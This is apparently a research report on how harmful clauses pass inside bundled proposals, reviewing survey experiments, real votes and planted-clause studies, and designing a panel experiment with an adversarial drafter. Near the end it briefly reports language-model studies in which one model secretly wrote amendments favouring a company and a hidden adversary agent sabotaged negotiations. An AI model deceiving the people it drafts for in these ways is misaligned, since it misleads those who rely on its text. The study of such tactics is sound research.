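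Support for a package may depend on whether the companion measure replaces the specific thing the harmful clause takes away. If it does, people can look at the net result, as Milkman and colleagues' participants seem to have done with forests and jobs. If the clause pollutes a river and the companion builds a library, people still face the whole loss and may give it extra weight.

This could greatly reduce the harm a package can contain and still pass. In the earlier five-member example, members 1–3 accept a clause if each loses no more than 4 from it. If they weight that loss by 2.25, the limit falls to about 1.8, well below the 2.8 above which the package leaves the panel worse off in total than passing nothing.

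Experiments with induced preferences may miss this protection, because committee members who earn points can easily subtract one number from another. To test it, researchers would have to vary whether the companion measure replaces what the clause takes away, while keeping that measure equally popular. Neither Milkman and colleagues nor the two American teams that studied climate packages did this.

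### Candidates as packages

A candidate is also a kind of package, because a voter can't choose one candidate's tax policy and another's position on abortion. Rodden and Gallego (2013), in *Issue-bundling*, used hypothetical candidates to study what happens when voters must take the two positions together. They randomly assigned 1,611 American survey respondents to one of four elections.

In the first election, two candidates differed only on economic policy. One wanted to raise social spending and taxes on the wealthy, and the other wanted to lower both. In the second, the candidates differed only on abortion and same-sex marriage. In the third, one candidate was liberal on everything and the other was conservative on everything. The fourth had four candidates, one for each combination of economic and moral positions.

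The economically conservative programme would count as a harmful clause by the majority standard, since only 27 percent chose it when the candidates differed on nothing else. Its support rose to 37 percent in the third election, where it was combined with conservative moral positions. It still lost, but the change was much larger among voters for whom the combination made the choice difficult.

| Share choosing an economically conservative candidate | Economic issues only | Two candidates, both kinds of issue | Four candidates |
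|---|---|---|---|
| All respondents | 27% | 37% | 26% |
| Economically left, morally conservative | 12% | 53% | 9% |
| Economically right, morally liberal | 38% | 30% | 35% |

Among voters who were economically left-wing but morally conservative, support for the economically conservative candidate rose by 41 points, from 12 to 53 percent. Only about 75 of these voters were in the two-candidate election with both kinds of issue, so the 53 percent could easily be off by 11 points. Another passage in the paper gives the figure as 50 percent, which is still far above 12 percent.

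Voters with the opposite combination of views changed much less. A drafter who offered them liberal moral positions in return for left-wing economics would have gained only 8 points. The drafter would therefore need to know not only which parts of a package members liked and disliked, but also which they cared about more.

The effect disappeared when voters had four candidates to choose from. Those who wanted left-wing economics and conservative morals could now choose a candidate who offered both, and only 9 percent accepted conservative economics. This corresponds to a second drafter offering A and B without H, except that the alternative was already on the ballot.

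Rodden and Gallego also found that packaging hurt some positions. Conservative moral positions won 48 percent when the candidates differed on nothing else, but only 37 percent when they came with conservative economics, which most respondents disliked. A drafter who wanted to pass the moral positions would have needed to attach them to something else.

### The effects side by side

The table separates studies that compare an unpopular item alone and in a package from studies that measure the effect of adding an item to a package.

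| Study | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Milkman and colleagues, second study | Logging bill alone, then with the park bill | 45% to 87% |
| Milkman and colleagues, extra test | Average single bill, then the combined law | 36% to 53% |
| Rodden and Gallego, all respondents | Conservative economics alone, then with conservative morals | 27% to 37% |
| Rodden and Gallego, economically left and morally conservative | Same comparison | 12% to 53% |
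| Fesenfeld, Germany | High fuel tax without, then with, popular measures | 30% to 59% (estimated share choosing the package) |
| Bergquist and colleagues | One social or economic programme added to a climate package | +6 to +12 points (chance of choosing the package) |
| Marshall and colleagues | One other policy added to a climate policy | −0.08 to 0.00 (rating from 0 to 1) |

The effects in the first four rows are closest to the bundling effect as defined here, but they range from 10 to 42 points, and the largest comes from a package that left people better off. So their average would not be a useful estimate for an adversarial package.

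All these respondents answered alone. Panel members may persuade each other to accept or reject a bad package, and a change in individual support can produce a larger or smaller change in how often panels approve. Respondents in the choice experiments couldn't reject both options, so we can learn little from their answers about how people would respond to different defaults.

Participants also faced no real consequences from their choices. When Milkman and colleagues asked how much of their own money participants would give to support or oppose a bill, some said as much as $10 million. People who give such answers about hypothetical money may also accept hypothetical job losses more readily than a council member would accept real ones. The surveys also described each measure in a sentence or two, which made an unpopular provision hard to miss, so they don't cover cases where a clause passes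 because nobody noticed it.

The researchers also chose the added measures, usually because advocates or legislators had proposed them. An adversarial drafter could choose measures that gain more support. In the experiment by Bergquist and colleagues, adding one social and one economic programme at random would gain 18 points on average, while adding the best of each would gain 23. The drafter could gain more by targeting particular voters, since conservative moral positions moved one group in Rodden and Gallego's survey by 41 points and the whole sample by only 10.

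## Real votes on the same clause inside a package and alone

Unlike survey respondents, legislators and shareholders can lose a great deal by approving a bad package, so their votes should be better evidence. However, they rarely vote on the same clause both inside a package and alone. The closest recent case is a proposal to stop American states from enforcing their own AI laws. The House of Representatives passed it as part of a budget bill in May 2025, and six weeks later the Senate voted 99–1 to remove it from the bill.

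### The moratorium on state AI laws

The House version barred states for ten years from enforcing any law "limiting, restricting or otherwise regulating" AI systems in interstate commerce. According to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, the drafters added the reference to interstate commerce and an exemption for criminal penalties shortly before the vote.

In *Summary of AI Moratorium Provisions and Impacts on State Laws*, Senator Maria Cantwell, a Democrat who opposed the clause, listed laws that it might block, including Colorado's rules on discrimination by AI systems and a Tennessee law against imitating a performer's voice. Supporters wanted one national rule instead of many state ones. There is no agreed measure of the gains and losses, so these votes can only test whether the clause was harmful by the majority standard.

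The companion measures were the tax cuts and spending plans of a Republican president whose party controlled both chambers.

| Date in 2025 | Chamber and question | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 22 May | House, bill with the clause | 215–214, one voting "present" |
| 1 July | Senate, remove the clause | 99–1 |
| 1 July | Senate, bill without the clause | 51–50 |
| 3 July | House, bill without the clause | 218–214 |

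The first result comes from the House Republican Cloakroom's *Wednesday May 21st 2025* (2025), the two Senate results from the Congressional Record's *Daily Digest* (2025), and the last from the law blog Inside Privacy.

The House never voted on the clause by itself. Members took up the resolution that brought the bill to the floor, according to the Congressional Record's *Providing for Consideration of H.R. 1, One Big Beautiful Bill Act* (2025). Democrats then moved to send the whole bill back to committee and lost, 212–216.

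#### A member who had not seen it

On 3 June, twelve days after voting for the bill, Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Republican from Georgia, wrote in a post reproduced by the Washington Examiner that she had not known about the clause and would have voted against the bill if she had. Two days later she told a House hearing that she had thought she was voting on "taxes, energy, and border security", MeriTalk reported. She said that members get the full text very close to the vote and that she had missed two pages, according to Latin Times' *Marjorie Taylor Greene Admits She Didn't Read Trump Spending Bill*.

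The clause was easy to miss. Greene wrote that it was on pages 278–279 of a bill that ran to 1,038 pages, according to a campaign group's *Guide to Congress' proposed 10-year moratorium on state AI laws*. It followed a passage about replacing old computer systems at the Department of Commerce.

If Greene had voted no and nobody else had changed sides, the bill would have failed 214–215. By her account, then, the clause passed because a deciding voter didn't notice it. In practice, if she had objected, the party's leaders would probably have removed the clause or found another vote. Other Republicans did know about the clause, since a House committee had approved it on 13 May. Some of them may have liked it, and others may have accepted it for the sake of the tax cuts. We can't tell from Greene's statement how many members were in each group. Experiments with planted clauses are a better way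 to measure how often readers miss one.

#### Why the two votes are hard to compare

Half of the House members who took part accepted the package (215 of 430), while only 1 percent of senators voted to keep the clause, an apparent bundling effect of 49 points. But no Democrat voted for the bill, with or without the clause. Among Republicans, 215 of 218 in the House accepted the package and 1 of 53 in the Senate voted to keep the clause, a difference of 97 points. Neither difference is a good estimate of the bundling effect, and the chambers' different membership is only one of the reasons.

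The clause had changed before the vote. Cantwell's summary describes a Senate version from 5 June that made the moratorium a condition of federal broadband grants. By the time of the vote, the clause would only have barred states that regulated AI from using a new $500 million fund (Insurance Journal, 2025). This was milder than the House's flat ban, but it gave some senators a new reason to object. Axios (2025) reported that Republican opponents wanted to keep their own states' AI laws and also disliked putting popular internet grants at risk.

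Senators had also had weeks to hear from opponents, including Republican governors and parents whose children had died after online harms. Greater attention to the clause probably explains some of the difference between the chambers. If the House had voted again on the same package after the publicity, at least Greene would have voted no.

The 99 votes to remove the clause overstate the opposition to it. One came from Ted Cruz, the Republican who had championed the clause. He had agreed on a weaker version with Marsha Blackburn, a Republican from Tennessee, but she backed out and he withdrew the compromise. Cruz claimed that their version could have "passed easily", according to WCCB Charlotte's *Senate strikes AI provision from GOP bill after uproar from the states*. He had an obvious interest in saying so, but once the deal had collapsed, a senator who favoured the clause had little to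 gain by voting with the losing side.

Blackburn's vote is also hard to interpret because she was judging the clause without the federal protections she wanted. She argued that Congress shouldn't block state laws until it had passed protections for children's safety and online privacy, MeriTalk reported. She might therefore have accepted a moratorium in a package that contained them, just as a council might reject a waste-water permit alone but approve it together with a treatment plant.

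Comparing the two House votes suggests that the clause lost the package almost no support. In May, when the package contained the clause, two Republicans voted no and a third voted "present". In July, after the Senate had removed it, two voted no. The Senate had also changed much else in the bill, so removing the clause may have gained some votes that other changes lost. Still, the result would encourage an adversarial drafter, because a clause that almost no senator would defend in public added little visible opposition to the package in the House.

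The Senate's procedure was less favorable to the drafter because it let any member propose removing a clause without defeating the rest of the bill. The clause's supporters also had nothing to offer in exchange for keeping it. Cruz voted for the bill without it. Thom Tillis of North Carolina, the only senator who voted to keep it, then voted against the whole bill, according to the Senate Press Gallery's *Tuesday, July 1, 2025* (2025).

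In December 2025 President Trump brought back a funding condition without a vote in Congress. His executive order denied some broadband money to states with "onerous" AI laws and created a task force to challenge state AI laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). A narrower House bill, introduced in July 2026, would have stopped states from adding requirements for AI developers in three areas, including outside audits. In November one of its two sponsors published a revised outline that would keep stronger state laws in force. Congress had still passed no comprehensive AI law by early December, according to Keith's *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (2026).

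### Charter changes attached to mergers

Shareholder votes provide many more cases, and the clause varies less between them. A company's managers need shareholders' approval to amend its charter, the document that sets out how the company is governed. Managers often want to add a staggered board, on which only some of the directors, typically a third, face election each year. Someone who buys a majority of the shares may then have to win two annual elections to take control, which protects the current managers from a takeover.

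Bebchuk and Kamar (2010), in *Bundling and Entrenchment*, collected data on 393 mergers of public companies between 1995 and 2007. Shareholders in those years strongly opposed staggered boards and generally would not approve one in a separate vote. Yet planners often made a staggered board part of the merger, so shareholders who wanted the merger had to accept the board too. Bebchuk and Kamar conclude that managers used mergers to introduce takeover defences that shareholders would probably have rejected in a separate vote.

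The shareholders in these mergers never voted on the staggered board separately, so Bebchuk and Kamar infer what they would have done from votes at other companies. A staggered board works much the same way everywhere, so this inference is safer than one from the House to the Senate. But companies that merge may differ from companies that don't, and some merged companies may have kept a staggered board because one of their predecessors already had one.

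Like Gilbert's seven legislators, these shareholders may have knowingly accepted a part they disliked to get the rest, because the managers who negotiated the merger did not want to offer it without the staggered board. Their vote was therefore not necessarily a mistake. It is also uncertain whether the board cost them anything, since economists disagree about whether staggered boards lower a company's value.

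The mergers in this sample are now old, and shareholders have changed. Kahan and Rock (2025), in *Bundling in Shareholder Voting on Cleansing Acts*, quote an earlier argument that insiders could win approval even for amendments that reduce shareholders' wealth, because scattered shareholders had trouble gathering and sharing information and because insiders could design coercive proposals. Kahan and Rock observe that since then, large institutions have come to hold more of the shares and shareholders have become more willing to ignore a board's voting advice.

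Professional investors are less likely to overlook a staggered-board clause on page 200 of a merger document, but those who notice it may still want the merger enough to vote yes. American securities rules address this problem by requiring companies to put separate matters to separate votes. The rules work only if someone correctly decides which matters are separate, and the company's own lawyers decide first.

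### Chile's rejected constitution

Voters can also reject a package that contains popular measures. On 4 September 2022, nearly 62 percent of Chilean voters rejected a draft constitution of 388 articles written by an elected convention. The draft promised rights to health care, education and housing, which had wide appeal. One of its most disputed provisions declared Chile a plurinational state, which would have given indigenous peoples more autonomy.

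This result looks like those from the simulated committees in which a hostile drafter defeats popular measures by packaging them badly, except that Chile's drafters wanted their package to pass. But the evidence on the separate parts is weak, because the public never voted on them and someone who tells a pollster that health care should be a right may still dislike the article that would create it. The result therefore can't show how many popular articles would have passed alone.

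The default may explain part of the result. President Gabriel Boric had said in July that the country should elect a new convention if voters rejected the draft. A voter who liked the social rights but disliked other parts could therefore hope for a better offer. In the five-member example, such a voter should reject the package if the chance of getting the popular measures back is high enough. That hope proved too optimistic, at least in the short run. A different body wrote a second, more conservative draft, which voters also rejected in December 2023.

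Chile's vote has an advantage over the other two cases because the drafters could not choose its format to suit a particular clause. The rules requiring a single national vote on the whole text were set before anyone knew what the text would contain.

### Who decides which clauses get a separate vote

Drafters usually choose the format, and they package clauses when they expect that to help the clauses pass. Opponents tend to force separate votes when they expect to win them. This can badly distort any comparison between packaged and separate votes.

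Suppose a legislature considers 100 disputed clauses. Sixty would pass if they were all voted on in packages, but only 40 would pass if each were voted on alone, so packaging raises the pass rate by 20 percentage points. The drafters package only the 50 clauses they are most confident about, and 45 of those pass. Opponents force separate votes on 30 clauses they expect to defeat, and three pass. A researcher who compared the pass rates, 90 percent in packages and 10 percent alone, would estimate the effect of packaging at 80 points, four times its true size.

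Comparing packaged clauses with clauses that received separate votes can also make packaging look less effective than it is. A drafter has no reason to package a clause that would easily pass alone, so the packaged clauses may be less popular to begin with. Similarly, managers have little reason to propose a staggered board separately unless they expect shareholders to approve it. Shareholders were generally unwilling to approve even these separate proposals, which makes Bebchuk and Kamar's inference more convincing.

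Opponents sometimes force a separate vote without expecting to win. During the same overnight session in which the Senate removed the AI clause, Democrats tried and failed to remove a scholarship programme (50–50), a limit on Medicaid payments (48–52), funding for the White House budget office (50–50) and a delay in new food-aid rules (45–55). They probably forced some of these votes to put Republicans on record. The AI clause became famous because it was the one removed, so studying that vote alone would make separate votes seem far more effective than they were that night.

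Those four votes may not show what senators thought of the provisions either. The bill eventually passed by a single vote, so a Republican who disliked one provision had reason to keep it if a colleague might oppose the bill without it. Members can hold a package together even when they vote on its parts separately.

Selection by drafters matters less for predicting what an adversarial drafter could achieve, because such a drafter would also choose the most promising package. In the example with 100 clauses, 90 percent may be a fair forecast of how often that drafter's packages would pass. But we still don't know how often the same 50 clauses would have passed alone, and we can't estimate that from the 30 clauses that opponents chose to fight.

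Researchers also tend to learn of a harmful clause only after someone has objected to it. Greene posted her complaint while the Senate still had time to act, and a separate vote on the clause followed within a month. A clause that nobody notices never gets a separate vote, so studies of real votes are likely to miss the packages that best concealed a harmful clause.

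## Tests of whether readers notice a planted clause

Researchers can avoid this problem by planting a defect in a document and counting the readers who find it. Medical journals have tried this on their peer reviewers, the outside experts who recommend whether to publish a paper. Like panel members, peer reviewers judge a text that someone else wrote, although they can also ask for changes.

### Errors planted in research papers

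In *Effects of training on quality of peer review* (2004), Schroter, Black and colleagues inserted nine major and five minor errors into each of three published papers about ways of organising clinical work. About 600 reviewers for the *BMJ*, a general medical journal, agreed to take part.

In a later analysis, *What errors do peer reviewers detect*, Schroter, Black and colleagues (2008) found that the average reviewer caught 2.58 of the nine major errors in the first paper, 2.71 in the second and 3.0 in the third. The reviewers hadn't rushed, averaging 117 minutes with training and 109 without, according to *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review*, which pools this trial with others. In an earlier *BMJ* experiment, Godlee, Gale and Martyn (1998) planted eight weaknesses in a paper, and reviewers commented on about two.

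Training helped a little. After reviewing the first paper, one group attended a full-day workshop, another received a package to study at home, and a third got no training. In the second paper, the workshop group found 2.96 major errors and the home-study group 3.14, compared with 2.13 for the untrained group. On the third paper, about six months later, the differences were smaller and no longer statistically significant. The pooled analysis of four trials with 616 reviewers finds no effect of training on review quality, but the trials' results were inconsistent and dropouts created a high risk of bias.

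Training also made reviewers harsher. On the second paper, 92 percent of the home-study group and 84 percent of the workshop group recommended rejection, compared with 76 percent of the untrained group. Each paper had nine major errors, so rejection was the right answer, and we can't tell whether training improved the reviewers' judgement or just made them more suspicious. A panel that became more suspicious without noticing more would also vote down good proposals, so an experiment on training would need to include some documents without errors.

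#### Noticing an error and rejecting the paper

Of the reviewers who later reviewed at least one more paper, 70 percent recommended rejecting the first, although on average they had found fewer than a third of its major errors. The paper had nine such errors, so a reviewer could miss most of them and still correctly recommend rejection. If reviewers had a 29 percent chance of noticing each error, independently of the others, about 95 percent of them would notice at least one. In a package with a single harmful clause, a reviewer has only one chance to notice a problem.

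The verdict is also a poor guide to whether a reviewer noticed a particular error. Reviewers most often found biased randomisation, a flaw in how a trial assigns patients to treatments. More than 60 percent of those who rejected a paper had spotted it, compared with fewer than 40 percent of those who didn't reject. Some reviewers therefore rejected the paper without noticing this flaw, and others appear to have noticed it and not rejected the paper. Panel members could likewise reject a package without noticing its harmful clause, or notice the clause and still accept the package.

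The 29 percent figure may not apply to a document with only one defect. Schroter and colleagues point out that some reviewers may have stopped looking once they had found enough to condemn the paper, in which case the figure understates what they could have found. However, the reviewers knew the papers were part of a study, and some looked harder after working out that the papers had been deliberately corrupted. The figure may therefore overstate what council members would notice in an ordinance, since they have no such warning.

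Another result makes it more plausible that readers stop early. The NHS's *Effect of revealing authors conflicts of interests in peer review* summarises an editorial that mentions a study in which 260 readers missed 95 percent of the 39 discrepancies in a clinical trial report. Each reader found about two on average, close to the number that reviewers found when there were only eight or nine to find. The documents and tasks were too different for a proper comparison, but the share of defects that people find in a document full of them is probably a poor guide to their chance of finding a single one. An experiment on harmful clauses should therefore plant one clause per document.

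#### Several readers instead of one

Suppose each of five panel members has a 29 percent chance of noticing the clause, independently of the others. There is an 82 percent chance that at least one of them notices it, but only a 15 percent chance that three or more do. A majority will therefore usually not know about the clause when they vote, unless a member who notices it can warn the rest.

The 82 percent figure is probably too high, because members tend to miss the same things. If only 8 percent of readers would notice a clause, all five members will miss it about two-thirds of the time. A member who does notice it also has to recognise that it matters, say so and be believed.

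The peer-review experiments can't test how working in a group affects what readers notice, since each reviewer worked alone. Trisha Greenhalgh, a professor of primary care at Oxford, complained in a letter to *Times Higher Education* that artificial studies of peer review remove its social context. Her objection applies even more to panels, whose members can question the drafter and one another before they vote. Those questions could help members notice a planted clause, but a member who assumes that a colleague has read the document may not read it herself.

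### Terms of service that demand a kidney

The best-known test of planted clauses used a contract that participants had little reason to read. In *The Biggest Lie on the Internet*, Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch (2016) invited 543 undergraduates to join a fictitious social network called NameDrop. Under its terms of service, NameDrop would share users' data with the US National Security Agency and with employers, and users would give up their first-born child as payment. Ninety-three percent accepted the terms, and 98 percent missed these clauses. Participants spent an average of 51 seconds on a text that takes at least 15 minutes to read.

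Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch ran a second experiment with 500 Americans aged 50 and over, reported in *Older Adults and "the Biggest Lie on the Internet"* (2022). The new terms required every user to give NameDrop a kidney within six months and to pay for the surgery. This time 417 people accepted the terms and 83 rejected them. When the researchers then asked everyone to describe any concerns about the policies, four mentioned the organ clause.

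So at least 79 people rejected the terms containing the kidney clause without mentioning it. They may have disliked the look of the contract, or the idea of another social network. In this older group, people who rejected the terms had not spent significantly longer on them than people who accepted. Among the undergraduates, those who declined had read for about 90 seconds longer. An experimenter who looked only at the older group's decisions might have concluded that 17 percent had noticed the clause, but fewer than 1 percent gave any sign of noticing it.

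The count of four out of 500 may miss some participants who noticed the clause. The question about concerns was open-ended, so people would mention the clause only if they remembered it and thought it worth writing down, and some may have taken it for a joke. But the true number can't be very large, because 72 percent of the participants spent a minute or less on the terms.

People's own accounts of their reading would not have helped. In the same survey, participants said they had spent around 12 or 13 minutes on the terms of service of real social networks when they joined, but they spent an average of 81 seconds on NameDrop's. A researcher therefore needs evidence beyond a panel member's word that she read the whole ordinance.

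#### Why a panel should do better

These results poorly predict how a ratifying panel would behave. The participants thought they were helping to evaluate a website before its launch. They had been told that they could delete their accounts afterwards, and the survey continued whether or not they agreed to the terms. Nobody else depended on their decision. Many also found such policies long, tedious and an obstacle to getting into the site.

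A council member has a duty to read what she votes on, and her constituents may hold her to it. She usually has more than a minute and may have staff to read the document for her. She also knows that the ordinance could take effect, whereas no court would enforce a contract for a stranger's kidney.

The *BMJ* reviewers are a better comparison, because they had agreed to look for faults and knew how. They still missed about two-thirds of the major errors. Finding a flaw in a trial's methods may be harder than finding a bad clause, though, since the reader has to know what the researchers should have done. The reviewers probably read some of the errors without recognising them. A panel can fail in the same way if a clause is written in technical language.

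### Longer documents get less attention per page

The NameDrop experiment with older adults also shows that people spend little extra time on a longer text. Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch describe a study by Steinfeld in which participants saw a policy of only 451 words directly on the screen. The table compares the time people spent on each text with the time needed to read it at 175 to 300 words a minute, a normal range for adults.

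| Text | Length | Time needed | Average time spent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steinfeld's policy statement | 451 words | 1.5–2.6 minutes | About 1 minute |
| NameDrop's terms of service | 4,741 words | 16–27 minutes | 81 seconds |
| NameDrop's privacy policy | 7,727 words | 26–44 minutes | 70 seconds |

The last row includes only the 112 people who chose to open the privacy policy. The other 388 agreed without opening it. Those who opened it spent no longer on it than people spent on the terms, which were less than two-thirds as long. People spent roughly half the time needed to read the short statement, and less than a tenth of the time needed to read the two long texts.

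Steinfeld's study used different participants, so the table doesn't prove that length caused the difference. Panel members surely read for longer than this. But if their reading time also grows more slowly than document length, each clause will get less attention in a long package than in a short one.

This matters more when an AI system drafts the text, because it can write a long text almost as easily as a short one. People wrote all the documents in these experiments, and readers may treat AI-written text differently. Some may check it more carefully because they distrust it, while others may check it less carefully because it is fluent and looks complete. Many panels will also get an AI-written summary, and members who read only the summary will miss the harmful clause if the summary omits it.

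### Fatigue in item-by-item votes

Separate votes put each provision in front of the panel, but they also give its members more decisions to make. Augenblick and Nicholson (2016), in *Ballot Position, Choice Fatigue, and Voter Behaviour*, studied how making more decisions affects voters in public elections. Some areas have more local contests than others, so the same contest can appear near the top of one voter's ballot and much further down another's. They used this difference to compare votes on the same contest after different numbers of earlier decisions.

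Voters who had already made more decisions were more likely to abstain or to take a shortcut, such as voting for the status quo or for the first candidate on the list. Augenblick and Nicholson estimate that without this choice fatigue, abstentions would have fallen by 8 percent, and 6 percent of the propositions in their data would have passed instead of failing.

*The effects of choice context on decision-making*, which uses the same kind of comparison, found that moving a proposition ten places down the ballot raised the share of "no" votes by 1.3 percentage points and the share of voters who left the question blank by 0.7 points. If both are shares of all ballots, the proposition lost about 2 points of support.

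Matsusaka (2016), in an article on ballot order in *Public Choice*, examined propositions in California from 1958 to 2014 and in Texas from 1986 to 2015. He found, by contrast, that propositions at the top of the ballot had no advantage over those at the bottom, though approval was lower when the ballot had more propositions. The two studies disagree about whether position matters, but both suggest that long ballots are bad for propositions.

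Voters tired by a long ballot seem to lean towards "no", so they may reject measures they would otherwise have approved. By contrast, a reader who skims a long package may approve a clause she would otherwise have rejected. Splitting a package into many votes could therefore keep out a few more harmful clauses but also defeat some popular measures.

Fatigue looks like a small problem when a package of five or ten provisions is split into separate votes. Its two-point effect is much smaller than the 10 to 42 points by which packaging raised support for unpopular items in the survey experiments. These studies don't show how a panel would behave if it had to vote separately on each of the 388 articles in Chile's draft constitution. Tired council members may also fall back on a different shortcut from the public's. If they are used to approving whatever the staff put forward, fatigue could push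 them towards "yes".

Fatigue can also distort measurements of the bundling effect. If the harmful clause always comes last in a long series of separate votes, some members may reject it because they are tired, and the effect will look larger than it is. An experimenter can prevent this by giving each panel the items in a random order.

### Separating attention from packaging

In an experiment on packages, the experimenter has to find out who noticed the clause without relying on how members voted. The simplest way is to test members after the vote, since asking beforehand would draw their attention to the clause. The experimenter could show each member several provisions, some from the document and some not, and ask which were in it.

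The false provisions are included to detect guessing. Suppose 60 percent of members say that the harmful clause was in the document, but 20 percent say the same of a similar clause that was not. Then only about half of all members recognised the harmful clause. The other half guessed, and a fifth of those guessed "yes", which accounts for the remaining 10 percentage points.

Members who recognised the clause and voted for the package accepted it knowingly if they also understood what it does, which a separate question can check. The test can't show whether members who didn't recognise the clause would have voted differently had they known about it. To find that out, the experimenter has to point the clause out to a random selection of members before they vote.

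Length needs its own comparison, because adding companion measures also makes a document longer. In the earlier example of a 45-point bundling effect, some of the 45 points could be due to members missing the clause in a longer text, and not to their wanting the companion measures. The experimenter can check by adding text that the panel has no opinion about, such as definitions and routine procedures. The pass rates might then look like this:

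| | Short document | Long document |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful clause without companion measures | 15% | 35% |
| Harmful clause with companion measures | 40% | 60% |

In this case, length accounts for 20 of the 45 points and the companion measures for 25. Real results are unlikely to divide so neatly. For example, companion measures might make more difference in a long document if members stop reading once they find something they like. An experimenter who compared only the short clause with the long package could not detect this or separate the effect of length from that of the companion measures.

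## A direct experiment: panels, ballots and an adversarial drafter

As of late 2026, no one appears to have run the direct experiment. The closest studies use language models, the kind of AI system behind ChatGPT, in place of people, and none of them combines a panel, an adversarial drafter and a harmful clause.

In *Vetoes and missed agreements in language-model bargaining*, Fuad Ali (2026) had copies of one model represent three groups, each instructed to get the best payoff for its group. One representative chose a single final offer, all three voted on it, and every group received a known fallback payoff if the offer failed. In games with conflicting interests, 15 of 24 offers passed under majority rule, and each left one group worse off than the fallback. Only two passed under unanimity, and both helped all three groups.

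In a later set of games, all under unanimity, proposers made 83 offers that would have left one group with fewer points than the fallback, and that group's representative voted no every time. One of these offers would have paid the groups 77, 33 and 71 points, against a fallback of 41, 42 and 42. This offer isn't harmful under the definitions used here, because two of the three groups gain and the total payoff rises from 125 to 181. The proposer was also trying to win points for its own group, and each offer was a single plan, with no companion measures to separate from the harm.

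*Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough* (Sarker, Choudhury and colleagues, 2026) uses both packages and a hidden adversary. Five language-model parties vote on deals that cover five issues, and a deal needs four votes to pass. But the adversary wants the talks to fail, so it sabotages good deals rather than trying to get bad ones passed. In *Deception in Reinforced Autonomous Agents* (Dogra, Pillutla and colleagues, 2024), one model wrote amendments that secretly benefited a company and another tried to identify the company, but nobody voted on the amendments.

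*All or Nothing* reports a survey experiment on ballot measures with several provisions. The survey randomly varied how people were asked for their support. Respondents gave extra weight to provisions they disliked, especially on the most complex and least polarised issue. The experiment did not include a panel or an adversary.

Nobody has run the experiment proposed below, and a pilot might change its numbers.

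### Choosing the clauses and companions

Before any panel meets, researchers need to know how much support each measure has by itself. They should ask a separate sample from the same population, because a panel member who has already judged the clause alone will watch for it and may try to vote consistently. Respondents who rate the clause should see it before any popular measure, since Milkman and colleagues' results suggest that a companion measure can raise support even in separate votes.

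Because the majority standard assumes full understanding, respondents should read a plain explanation of the clause and answer a few questions about what it does. Researchers could keep clauses that at most 30 percent of the sample would accept. If members voted independently, a panel of five drawn from that population would pass such a clause at most about 16 percent of the time. Researchers might require at least 70 percent support for companion measures, and a panel would then pass each one alone at least about 84 percent of the time.

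### The ballots

Researchers would then randomly assign panels of five to ten groups. Two groups would vote on the clause alone. The other eight would use four kinds of ballot, with one group per ballot seeing companion clauses chosen at random and another seeing companion clauses chosen by the adversary.

| Ballot | What members read | Companion measures |
|---|---|---|
| Clause alone | Summary | None |
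| Clause alone | Full text, with neutral padding | None |
| Item by item | Equal summaries of every provision | Random or adversarial |
| Package | Equal summaries of every provision | Random or adversarial |
| Package | Full text only | Random or adversarial |
| Package that any member can have divided | Full text only | Random or adversarial |

Each panel should vote on only one proposal, because a panel that finds a bad clause in its first document would search the second more carefully.

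Equal summaries give each provision the same number of words and the same prominence, so members are unlikely to miss the clause. If the summarised package passes more often than the summarised clause alone, it is probably mainly because members want the other provisions. In the full-text groups, members must find the clause themselves. One clause-alone group reads a text padded to the length of the full package, to separate the effect of length from that of the other provisions.

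The item-by-item panels read the same summaries as one of the package groups, so only the ballot differs. If the clause passes almost as often on the item-by-item ballot as in the package, then either seeing the companions softened members' opposition or members traded votes. The discussion transcripts should help distinguish these two explanations.

On the divisible ballot, any member can request a separate vote on every numbered provision without the others' agreement. This resembles the Senate procedure that removed the clause on state AI laws. This defence may be easy to use, because it needs only one alert member, while voting down the package takes three. It would not help if all five members missed the harmful clause, and it may help little if the member who notices it stays quiet.

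Random companions come from the same list of popular measures that the adversary uses, and each package contains the same number of them. The difference in acceptance between the two versions therefore measures the effect of the adversary's selection. If panels accept the clause just as often with random companions, even an honest drafter could lead a panel to accept a bad clause by putting it in the same document as popular measures.

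The drafter should prepare each panel's package before the researchers assign the panel to a group. Without knowing which ballot the panel will use, the drafter can't tailor the package to it or work harder on some groups than on others. Real drafters usually know the voting rules and write for them, so a follow-up should tell the drafter the ballot in advance and measure how much protection the ballot still provides.

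### Payoffs, policies and people outside the panel

With induced preferences, researchers know the harm exactly. They could use the five-member panel from the section on theory, with each unit worth a dollar. Every member starts with $10, clause H takes $3 from each, and the companion clauses add or subtract smaller amounts. The setter model then predicts the vote on any package. If members reject packages that would leave them slightly better off, the experiment shows how large a gain they require.

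The researchers can write the payoffs into the provisions instead of handing out a chart, so that members can miss the clause. One section of a four-page document might say that each member shall pay $3 into a maintenance fund. A member who skimmed past it would discover the loss only when she was paid.

Amounts of money may be too easy to compare, though. Weighing a polluted river against a library is harder than subtracting 3 from 4. Baranski and colleagues' committees also compromised less when artificial sites replaced real interest groups. The experiment therefore needs a second set of materials, consisting of realistic ordinances for a fictional town. One clause might let the town discharge more waste water upstream of a neighbour, and another might let the city manager dismiss the auditor.

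These ordinances have no payment chart to show which clauses are harmful. The researchers want the experiment to work, so they should leave that decision to independent judges. They could ask ten, such as municipal lawyers, auditors and former council members from different parties. The judges would read each clause without knowing the hypothesis or the companion clauses, and rate its effects on residents and on outsiders. A clause would qualify if at least eight judges called it harmful and the separate sample also rejected it. The second condition excludes clauses that experts dislike but the public would accept on their own.

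A second group of judges should read each clause alongside each possible companion and remove any companion that changes the clause's effect, such as a treatment plant that cleans the extra waste water.

#### Harm to a real charity

Testing the outsider standard requires a version in which somebody outside the panel actually loses. The researchers could set aside $50 for a charity on behalf of each panel and return $40 of it to the research budget if H passes. The companions pay the members. A no vote preserves the donation, unlike in Güth and van Damme's games.

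H gives the members nothing in this version, so most of them should reject it when it is offered alone. Researchers could vary the value of the companions from 50 cents to $5 per member to find out how much it takes for a majority to give up the charity's money. They would have to make and document the payments, because members who suspect that the charity is imaginary have no reason to protect it.

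Even small donations can reveal large differences in persuasiveness. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) let participants give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after a conversation. Compared with a neutral chat, professional canvassers raised the average gift by about 7 pence and an AI system raised it by about 21 pence.

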